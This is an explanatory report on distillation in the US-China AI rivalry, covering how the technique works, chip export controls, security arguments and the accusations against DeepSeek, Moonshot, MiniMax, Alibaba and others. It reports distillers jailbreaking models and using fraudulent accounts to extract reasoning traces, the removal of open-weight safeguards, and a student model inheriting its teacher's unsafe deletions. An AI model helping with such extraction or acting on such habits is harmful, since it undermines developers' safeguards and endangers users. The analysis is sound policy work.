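# Distillation in the US-China AI competition: can export controls and access rules slow the copying of frontier capabilities?

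## What is distillation, and how did it become an issue between the United States and China?

Distillation is a way of training one artificial intelligence (AI) model, called the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, called the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own very large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. But anyone who can buy answers from a model can also distil it, even without the owner's consent. The dispute between the United States and China is about this unauthorised distillation. US companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of distilling Claude, GPT and other frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) on a large scale and in breach of the owners' terms of use.

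Businesses that build software on such a model usually reach it through an application programming interface (API), a paid channel that lets a program send requests and receive answers. The owner keeps the model's weights, or parameters, which are the very large set of numbers that make up the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, as Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*.

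### How a language model is built, and where a teacher comes in

A language model predicts text one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's weights in stages to improve these probabilities.

In pre-training, the model processes trillions of words of text, and at each position the training program adjusts the weights to make the token that came next a little more probable. This gives the model most of its knowledge of facts, languages and code. At this point it can only continue text, so it may well follow a question with another question. Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers, by much the same procedure.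 In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, with no answer to copy. Each attempt is scored, for example by a program that checks whether code runs or by a second model trained on people's preferences, and the training program makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

A teacher model is useful at nearly every stage after pre-training. It can write the answers used for SFT. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on this part of training, argues in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* that, at scale, these answers are now better than those of most human writers. A teacher can also produce preference data for RL by picking the better of two answers. Lambert estimates that each judgment costs $1 to $10 or more from a person and less than a cent from a model. Finally, a teacher can write practice tasks for the student and grade its attempts. *Detecting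 and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a report from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the last two uses among the campaigns the company detected.

In the Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert points out that the student has to generate these attempts itself rather than use another model's text, and that generating them takes most of the computing power used in RL. A developer with an unlimited supply of teacher answers would still need a great many chips. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told US senators in April 2026 that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip parts of the training process, but not steal a model wholesale (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Stealing the model itself would require the file of weights,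 which for a leading model probably runs to several terabytes.

Many recent models write out their reasoning step by step before giving a final answer. This text, called the reasoning trace, is more useful to a student model than any other output because it contains the method. The final answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which gives the student little to imitate. Providers of closed models have mostly stopped showing traces. Google displayed Gemini's for a time and then hid them, and Interconnects gives fear of distillation as the likely reason. According to Lambert, distillers have responded partly by jailbreaking, which means using prompts designed to make a model break its own rules, and partly by turning to open-weight teachers, whose traces anyone can read in full.

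### The 2015 technique and today's usage

The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), a paper by three Google researchers who wanted to shrink their own systems rather than copy a rival's. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models gives better results than using any one of them, but running them all for millions of users is expensive. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that one small model could learn what such a group had learned. Hinton and his colleagues found a more general way to do this.

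They started from the observation that the probabilities a trained model assigns to wrong answers are informative. An image classifier that sees a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two reflects what the model has learned about how things resemble each other. The label "BMW" alone doesn't contain this information, so they trained the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities, which they called soft targets.

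To see what the student gains, suppose the text so far is "The film was" and only four words can follow. Training changes the student's raw score for each word in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability. With soft targets, the target is the teacher's probability for that word, while with text alone it is 1 for the word the teacher happened to write, here "good", and 0 for the others.

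| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push with soft targets | Push with the text "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| great | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| long | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| purple | 0.01 | 0.40 | −0.39 | −0.40 |

As the row for "great" shows, soft targets raise the word's probability in the student because the teacher rates it a likely continuation. Training on the single written word instead lowers it, by exactly as much as it lowers "long", which is less than a third as likely according to the teacher. If a developer sends the teacher the same request a thousand times and the software draws each word according to the teacher's probabilities, about 300 answers will have "great", and the average effect of all the answers on the student will be the same as with soft targets. Text can therefore pass on the same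 information, but the developer has to buy many more answers.

Hinton and colleagues added one refinement. A confident teacher's smaller probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training, so the researchers flattened the list with a setting called temperature, T. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for option i, then its probability is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

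At the usual temperature, T = 1, the teacher in the example gives the four words probabilities of 60, 30, 9 and 1 per cent. At T = 2 the probabilities are about 45, 32, 17 and 6 per cent, so the unlikely words have more influence on what the student learns. The student trains at the same raised temperature and runs at T = 1 after training.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was trained on the large network's soft targets. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single number, the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test, though it had seen none in training. It had learned the shape from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave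 to other digits. In speech recognition, one student kept more than 80 per cent of the gain in accuracy that a group of ten models had over a single model.

A customer of a commercial API can seldom do any of this, because the API returns text and withholds the full list of probabilities behind each token. Matching probabilities token by token also requires the teacher and student to cut text into the same tokens, and models from different companies generally do not. Lambert says this is partly why the technique thrives within a company's own family of models. When people now say that a Chinese model "distils from" Claude or GPT, they mean that the developer collects the teacher's text and trains on it, usually by SFT. This is still related to matching probabilities. Lambert's lecture shows that in a later variant, where one highly probable answer from the teacher replaces the full spread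 of answers it might have given, the training objective reduces to ordinary SFT.

### Ordinary uses

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Google distils its larger Gemini models into the faster, cheaper Gemini Flash series. One earlier version of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet outperformed the larger Opus for a while, and Interconnects attributes much of that Sonnet's strength to Anthropic's distillation of Opus. Chinese developers also distil their own models. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek had separate groups train expert teacher models, then distilled them into one final student model.

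Academic researchers also distil commercial models, which Toner describes as widely accepted so long as they are not building a commercial competitor. Some of the resulting datasets of prompts and answers are public. Lambert puts Stanford's 2023 Alpaca dataset at 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset for training reasoning models, at 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. The supervised fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, a model Lambert worked on, came to 20 billion tokens.

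Providers' terms of service have long prohibited using a model's outputs to build a competitor. According to Interconnects, American academics and open-model developers worried about this clause in 2022 and 2023, but largely stopped worrying in 2024 because no provider had taken action against the smaller builders. Distillation is unauthorised when it violates this clause. The procedure may be identical to the one used to create a university dataset, but the difference lies in who owns the teacher model and what the student model is for. Anthropic and other US companies call unauthorised distillation a "distillation attack".

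### Controls on chips, terms of use for models

Meanwhile, the US government had focused on hardware. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that developers need to train and run frontier models. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the restrictions spread from chips to the machinery and software for making them, and then to the machinery's components. In October 2023 BIS tightened the limits on chips after concluding that the first version still let China buy products almost as good for training as the best, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. A later update added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on. In January 2026 the government loosened its policy and began to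 consider licences for Nvidia's powerful H200 chip case by case, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter to 25 October before it stopped shipping them, as Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

A limit on chip sales does not stop anyone from paying for a model's answers. The only rule that came close to covering the models themselves was an export control on certain model weights, which the outgoing Biden administration created in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally removed the weights control in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Even in force, the control would have covered the file of weights, not the text a model produces through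 an API. US companies also earn money by selling that text to businesses, and stricter checks on buyers put off legitimate customers, so the companies mostly decided for themselves whom to serve. Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security. A developer who gets around such a restriction breaches a contract, but it is less clear whether doing so also breaks a law. The government has intervened directly at least once, in June 2026, when it had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models withdrawn over security concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

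### Chronology

DeepSeek's R1 linked distillation to the debate over chip export controls. If a Chinese company could come close to the best American models without free access to the best chips, then either the controls mattered less than Washington had hoped or the company had used American models to train its own. OpenAI alleged the latter, and the dispute has widened since.

- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose arrival many commentators called a "Sputnik moment" for the United States, as Just Security recalls.
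- February 2026: OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published information about distillation of their models by Chinese companies.
- 23 April 2026: A White House memo accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026).
- July 2026: Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, and a White House official accused it of distilling Claude Fable 5, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*.
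- September 2026: Three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in a joint advisory, which the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) addressed to American AI developers.
- 19 November 2026: A BIS rule took effect that extends the chip controls to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

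## Why do governments treat it as a security matter?

Companies normally deal with breaches of their terms of use alone, but the White House took up distillation in April 2026. That month Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agency heads a memo on industrial-scale distillation campaigns. He alleged that the distillers used proxy accounts to hide and jailbreaks to expose proprietary information, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that in September the NSA, CISA and FBI said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

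Officials and analysts in Washington give four reasons for treating distillation as a security problem. They say it narrows an American lead built on computing power and lets rivals benefit from research they did not fund. They also fear that distilled models lack the original models' safeguards, and that the copied capabilities will reach China's armed forces and security services.

### The lead in computing power

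The chip controls are meant to preserve a large American lead in computing power. The United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14 per cent, according to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. American developers can therefore run more experiments and train models for longer. Their models' answers are partly a product of that computing, so a Chinese developer that collects the answers gets some benefit from chips it could not buy.

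The size of that benefit is uncertain. Peter Wildeford and Theo Bearman, two policy researchers who want sanctions on the distillers, acknowledge in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that a teacher's outputs can interact unpredictably with the student's other training data, and that the student does not always improve. They also worry about overestimating China. In the Cold War, American policymakers planned badly because they wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken them in long-range missiles. A Chinese model that owes part of its strength to Claude may likewise make its developer look more self-sufficient than it is. If so, the American lead is more secure than test scores suggest, because the developer will need a better teacher to make the same kind of gain again.

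Whether a few months' lead is a security matter depends largely on how much one expects AI to speed up its own development. Wildeford and Bearman expect AI to take over more and more of AI research, and they point out that Anthropic already builds Claude with Claude. A coding agent (a model that writes and runs software with little supervision) can generate training data and automate the testing of new models. A company that distils a good one also gets a tool for building its next model, so its gains may compound. On this view, a country that is slightly ahead when progress speeds up could pull far ahead. Someone who expects progress to stay gradual has much less reason to see a few lost months as more than a commercial setback.

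### Research that somebody else paid for

OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Wildeford and Bearman cite. The companies have to recover this money from subscriptions and API fees. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and its owner sells 500 trillion tokens before a newer model replaces it. The owner must charge $4 per million tokens to recover that cost, on top of the cost of running the model. A rival that saved half of the development cost by distilling could charge $2 less and still break even. If the rival gave the weights away, other companies could sell access to the model without recovering any research costs. If this happened often enough, investors would have less reason to pay for the next frontier model.

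This free-rider argument is logically sound, but low Chinese prices are poor evidence that it describes the present market, because they have several other possible explanations. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models together with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, reported that leading Chinese developers run at heavy losses, supported by state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also points to more efficient computing and model compression. It found Chinese models selling for as little as one-seventeenth of the price of comparable American ones, according to a Chinese translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

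List prices can also mislead, because a weaker model may need more tokens to finish the same job. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI models, compared the cost of reaching similar performance on 13 benchmarks. One American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

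Cheap models also benefit their users, many of them American. The House investigators found that US companies, from start-ups to the Fortune 500, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they cost little and are easy to customise. Everyone else therefore gains some of what a few frontier developers lose, at least while those developers keep investing.

### Do distilled models lack safeguards?

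American developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Many also run separate filters on their servers to check requests and answers. A distiller can't copy these filters by collecting text. And if it collects millions of answers about coding, few will be refusals, so the student model gets little training in refusing. The White House has warned that distillation could weaken safety features in this way, according to NewKerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026).

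Wildeford and Bearman think the release of a poorly guarded Chinese model also makes it easier for American companies to justify releasing models with similar weaknesses. Several of these companies decide whether to release a model based on how much risk it adds to what is already available, and such a model adds less once the Chinese one is public.

Government tests have found weak safeguards in several Chinese models, though the results vary. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. *Security Stress Test*, published by the research group FAR.AI in May 2026, found that DeepSeek's later V4-Pro blocked every direct harmful request, but that attackers with little skill still got past its safeguards at least 98 per cent of the time.

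GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, resisted misuse better. CAISI gave it 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and it refused most of them even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks in developing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to attack a system. These tasks had no stated malicious purpose.

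The safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 also failed to stop it from attempting exploits and network attacks in tests that CAISI ran with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. However, K3 was less capable than the best American models. It completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

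These tests can't establish whether distillation caused the weakness. For that, researchers would need to compare two versions of a model, one trained with a teacher's answers and one without. The GLM-5.2 comparison also mixes the effect of filters with the effect of training. CAISI tested the American models with their server filters on, as the public uses them, and the Chinese models without added filters, as someone who downloads them would run them. This is still a fair picture of what each user can get.

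There is better evidence that developers' own choices matter. Z.ai is among the six companies that the September advisory accuses of distillation, yet its model refused more requests than those of other accused companies. V4-Pro refused every direct request, which suggests that DeepSeek had trained it to refuse, though not robustly. Many Chinese developers have shown little public interest in safety testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only nine models had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), though the companies may have tested others in private.

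DeepSeek has since shown that a developer can choose differently. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy under which it will test every model it plans to release openly. The tests will be run without server-side filters, because the filters are not included with the released weights. They cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that a model will need approval from an internal ethics committee if it is at least as capable as the strongest existing open-weight model in one of these areas. The threshold rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger open-weight model, which makes DeepSeek's next release easier to approve. Wildeford and Bearman's worry about American companies applies here too.

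Distillation may still do some harm of its own. In an April 2026 experiment by Dang and colleagues, a student model picked up its teacher's habit of unsafe deletions even though the researchers had filtered the training data by keyword. It made such deletions 100 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the baseline, according to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*. But the worry about Claude is that students fail to pick up its good habits. If anything, the experiment suggests that a student could inherit some of a careful teacher's caution.

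The cause of weak safeguards may not matter much for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Nexairi cites another April paper, by Yong and colleagues, who removed the safeguards of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 for about $500. The House investigators put the cost for Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars in computing. Even a student model that inherited all of Claude's refusals could lose them within days of release. The more serious concern is how much distillation adds to the abilities of a model whose safeguards anyone can remove.

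### Armed forces and security services

American officials have reason to believe these models are useful in war. The US military reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and later in support of strikes on Iran. Officials also assume that the Chinese military can use any capability a Chinese company has, because the state's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages the transfer of commercial technology to the armed forces.

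Two studies are the usual evidence that this is happening. In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, reported that procurement documents asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models, that pilots were under way, and that the Chinese military and police were already using the models in some settings. In February 2026 Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an analysis of more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the Chinese military issued in 2023 and 2024. Wildeford and Bearman say it shows the military actively trying to bring AI into command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, in part through DeepSeek's models.

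The CSET requests describe what the military wanted, which may differ from what it received, and all of them predate the release of DeepSeek's R1. Jamestown's evidence is closer to actual use. Both studies support the claim that capabilities move from Chinese companies to the armed forces, but neither traces any ability of these systems to an American model. DeepSeek has capable engineers of its own, and the military might have ordered the same tools if the company had never queried Claude or GPT. Procurement records can't show how much of the capability came from American models. The evidence on Russia has a similar gap. According to a CSIS analysis that Wildeford and Bearman cite, Russian military developers have adapted DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for use in Ukraine.

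A later Jamestown article, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), has more direct evidence. Cheung reviewed dozens of Chinese papers and found military researchers distilling American models themselves. In one case, members of a military unit that may belong to the Rocket Force used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train smaller models that summarise computer code almost as well. In another, Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police had OpenAI's InstructGPT write eight responses to each question, corrected the weaker ones by hand and used them to improve their own model.

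These are modest experiments with teacher models that were old by 2026. Cheung argues that Chinese journals publish work a year or two after it is done, so the papers show the minimum that the military can do. That is reasonable, but some of the article's other examples need checking. For instance, its footnotes for removing watermarks and for hiding commands in pictures of tanks cite papers with titles about other subjects. Cheung concludes that distilling Western models plays an important but "not decisive" role in Chinese AI.

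The military may also be slower to use such models than the procurement records suggest. According to Huxiu, CNAS judged that leading Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy use and slow responses had so far prevented wide deployment. Distilling them into smaller models could reduce both problems, and it doesn't require an American teacher model. Engineers at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group have distilled surveillance models to run on the processors inside street cameras. Cheung found that most Chinese research on distillation for public security appears to use Chinese teachers, although some of these may have learned from Western models.

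### China's answer

Chinese officials call distillation a standard technique, and Beijing encourages it as a way to make AI cheap for industry. Factories and hospitals seldom need a frontier model, because a small distilled model that does one job well and runs on inexpensive chips is often enough. This matters more in a country that cannot freely buy the best chips.

The policy fits China's wider ambition to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", a goal set by its State Council that the House committee notes with some alarm. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, China presented its plans as a way to help developing countries close the digital divide. The editors of the journal *Wenhua Zongheng*, who introduced the Chinese translation of the CNAS report, see American talk of security threats as lobbying for an old policy of suppressing China. They think Washington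 really fears losing the power it gets from controlling technology that other countries depend on.

Some Chinese scholars go further than the officials. Han Shuo of Xiangtan University, whose work Cheung cites, proposes a compulsory licence that would let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the owners objected. Han presents this as a remedy for "malicious monopolies".

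The two governments do not disagree about the technique itself. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reported that the American agencies' advisory recognises distillation as legitimate and useful in AI research. The agencies object to how Chinese companies obtained the answers they used for distillation, and calling the technique standard practice does not address the use of false accounts.

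### The charge of hypocrisy

American developers trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, mostly without permission. When Anthropic published its accusations in February 2026, Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". The year before, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Given that history, Anthropic has little standing to complain that others have learned from its text without permission.

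Just Security replies that American companies answer for their conduct in American courts, while Chinese developers are largely out of reach. The settlement partly supports this, because the authors sued and Anthropic paid. But the payment was for pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use, so an author whose book Anthropic had bought and scanned was owed nothing. And some distillers are within reach of American law. Wildeford and Bearman point out that Alibaba has substantial business outside China, and that American companies may be able to sue some of the proxy services that sell access to their models.

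Just Security also argues that the government's security interest does not depend on the innocence of American companies. This is the stronger reply to the charge of hypocrisy, but it does not defend the complaint about unpaid-for research, which the charge weakens most because that complaint rests on a claim to fair treatment. The charge does little to weaken the military argument, since Washington would object equally to a capability that helps the Chinese armed forces no matter who wrote the text that Claude learned from.

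## What are Chinese companies known to have done?

Nearly all the public evidence comes from the American companies that own the models, or from US agencies that work with them. A provider can see every request it receives and can often trace who sent it, but it can't see what a Chinese developer then does with the answers. So the evidence that Chinese developers used American models heavily and against the rules is stronger than the evidence that they used particular answers to train particular models.

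### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic gave the most detailed account in its report of 23 February 2026, which said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in a letter to two US senators (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). The table combines these accusations with the targets of the Alibaba campaign. The targets come from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank. In "agentic" tasks, a model plans and carries out many steps by itself, often by operating other software.

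| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests sought | How Anthropic linked them to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe versions of political questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
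| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched the company's public product plans |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | Anthropic called the operators affiliates of Alibaba and its Qwen lab |

DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, at about 1 per cent of the February total, but its requests are the easiest to connect with training. In some, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led there. The result resembles a reasoning trace, and few ordinary customers would need thousands of them. In others, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Such grades are useful in reinforcement learning, but developers also use strong models to grade answers when they are only testing their own models, so these requests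 are weaker evidence of training.

DeepSeek also used Claude to write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks the company probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from banned topics. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude as a convenient source of the many rewritten questions it needed to satisfy Chinese rules, and this part of the campaign had little to do with catching up with Claude.

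Moonshot spread its requests over hundreds of accounts of different types. It first collected material on a wide range of skills, then concentrated on extracting and reconstructing Claude's reasoning traces. The later requests are better evidence of distillation than the earlier ones for code and data analysis, which a paying business would also make.

MiniMax is the only one of the three companies that Anthropic says it caught before the company had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic presents this as a distiller chasing the newest capabilities, but a company that used Claude to write software would also switch quickly. US agencies later said that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for software development, so some of the 13 million exchanges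 may have been ordinary work by a customer whom Anthropic had barred. The match with MiniMax's product plans is stronger evidence of distillation because it connects the traffic to the training of a particular model.

The counts are also hard to compare because one exchange can be a whole task or only one step of it. A coding agent usually sends the result of each step in a new request, so if a task takes 30 steps, 13 million exchanges amount to about 430,000 tasks. Grading an answer takes one exchange. MiniMax therefore did not necessarily learn 87 times as much as DeepSeek, even though its total is about 87 times as large.

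Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It did not publish the logs, the names of the researchers or an estimate of how many answers the developers used in training. It did publish an approximation of one of the prompts, a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Anthropic concedes that the prompt may look harmless, but says that variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all directed at the same narrow skill.

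Publishing such records could expose individual employees and would show the next distiller what Anthropic looks for, so there are good reasons to withhold them. The company says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities, so some outsiders have been able to check parts of its account. But readers of the report have to take the attribution largely on trust.

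A lawsuit could change that, since the accused companies could demand to see the evidence. Anthropic had not announced one the day after its report, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, and much of the online reaction was sceptical. Anthropic also has a stake in how Washington reads its findings, because it has long supported chip controls and argued in the same report that distillation strengthens the case for them. That is a good reason to want the evidence made public, but it does little to suggest that Anthropic invented millions of requests, particularly when it was telling other companies what to look for.

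### The Alibaba figures

Anthropic addressed its letter about Alibaba, dated 10 June 2026, to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, before a hearing on AI. The company said the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts and was the largest of its kind it knew of. Freifeld reported that the company also warned that distillation could help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

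The 28.8 million exchanges over those 45 days average about 640,000 a day, or 26 per account. A programmer working with a coding agent could easily send more than that. The similarity of the requests and common control of the accounts would distinguish distillation from ordinary use by many programmers. Anthropic's phrase "operators affiliated with" Alibaba could describe either Alibaba's own staff or a contractor who collected data on the company's behalf.

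On 10 September Anthropic published a longer report, which named seven Chinese developers. Besides those it had accused before, they included Xiaomi, the phone and car maker, and Zhipu, now known as Z.ai. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports 151 million exchanges in one Alibaba operation, which targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. That is more than five times the number in the June letter.

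The September report also described a different way of collecting answers. According to ClawBeat, some developers fed Claude conversations from their own models' users, and some silently passed their customers' requests to Claude, so people who thought they were using a Chinese model were getting answers from an American one. These practices give a distiller real users' questions, which it can't easily write for itself. Passing on customers' requests also means that some of the exchanges served a live product as well as any later training.

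The Chinese business outlet Caixin covered this part of the report in *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The article led with the allegation that Chinese developers had leaked their own users' data to Anthropic's model, and named DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot. If the allegation is true, those users have a complaint against the developers that has nothing to do with Anthropic's terms of use.

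SCSP counts "at least 44.8 million" exchanges and roughly 49,000 accounts across the February and June accusations. The four companies' separate figures add up to 45.35 million. The gap seems to exist because Anthropic rounded its February total down to 16 million. SCSP's total excludes the September figures. The 151 million may include some or all of the 28.8 million from the spring, so adding the two could count the same exchanges twice. SCSP warns that the numbers are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

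### What OpenAI and Google reported

On 12 February 2026, eleven days before Anthropic made its accusation, OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI" and other American developers. OpenAI said it had detected new, disguised methods of getting past its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). It had started raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, reported in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) that OpenAI made the memo public and said the copying had continued over the past year.

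OpenAI's accusation carries some weight alongside Anthropic's because the two rivals, which have separate customer records, both named DeepSeek in the same month. The accusations are not fully independent, because Anthropic shares indicators with other developers and one company's suspicion could have guided the other's search. OpenAI also competes directly with DeepSeek and was writing to a committee that already distrusted Chinese technology companies.

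Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's memo, is often cited with the other two, but its section on distillation names no Chinese company. Google said it had stopped frequent attempts to distil Gemini by private companies and researchers "all over the world". Elsewhere in the report it identifies hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, so it was not avoiding the subject of China. It said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by state-backed hacking groups during 2025.

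Google described a campaign in which someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make it reveal its full reasoning. The prompts covered a wide variety of tasks, and Google concluded that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign while it was happening and protected the reasoning traces, so the attempt may have failed. Nothing in Google's account connects this campaign to the one Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, although that one was of similar size, at 150,000 exchanges.

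### The joint advisory and its dates

The US government made the broadest accusation. In a September 2026 advisory, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI said that six Chinese companies had taken billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The table gives the periods and some of the models the agencies listed. The models for Z.ai come from a summary of the advisory by CyberInsider, a security news site.

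| Developer | Period | American models on the agencies' list include |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 |
| Moonshot AI | since at least mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gpt-oss-20b |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro |
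| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 |
| Z.ai | by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 |

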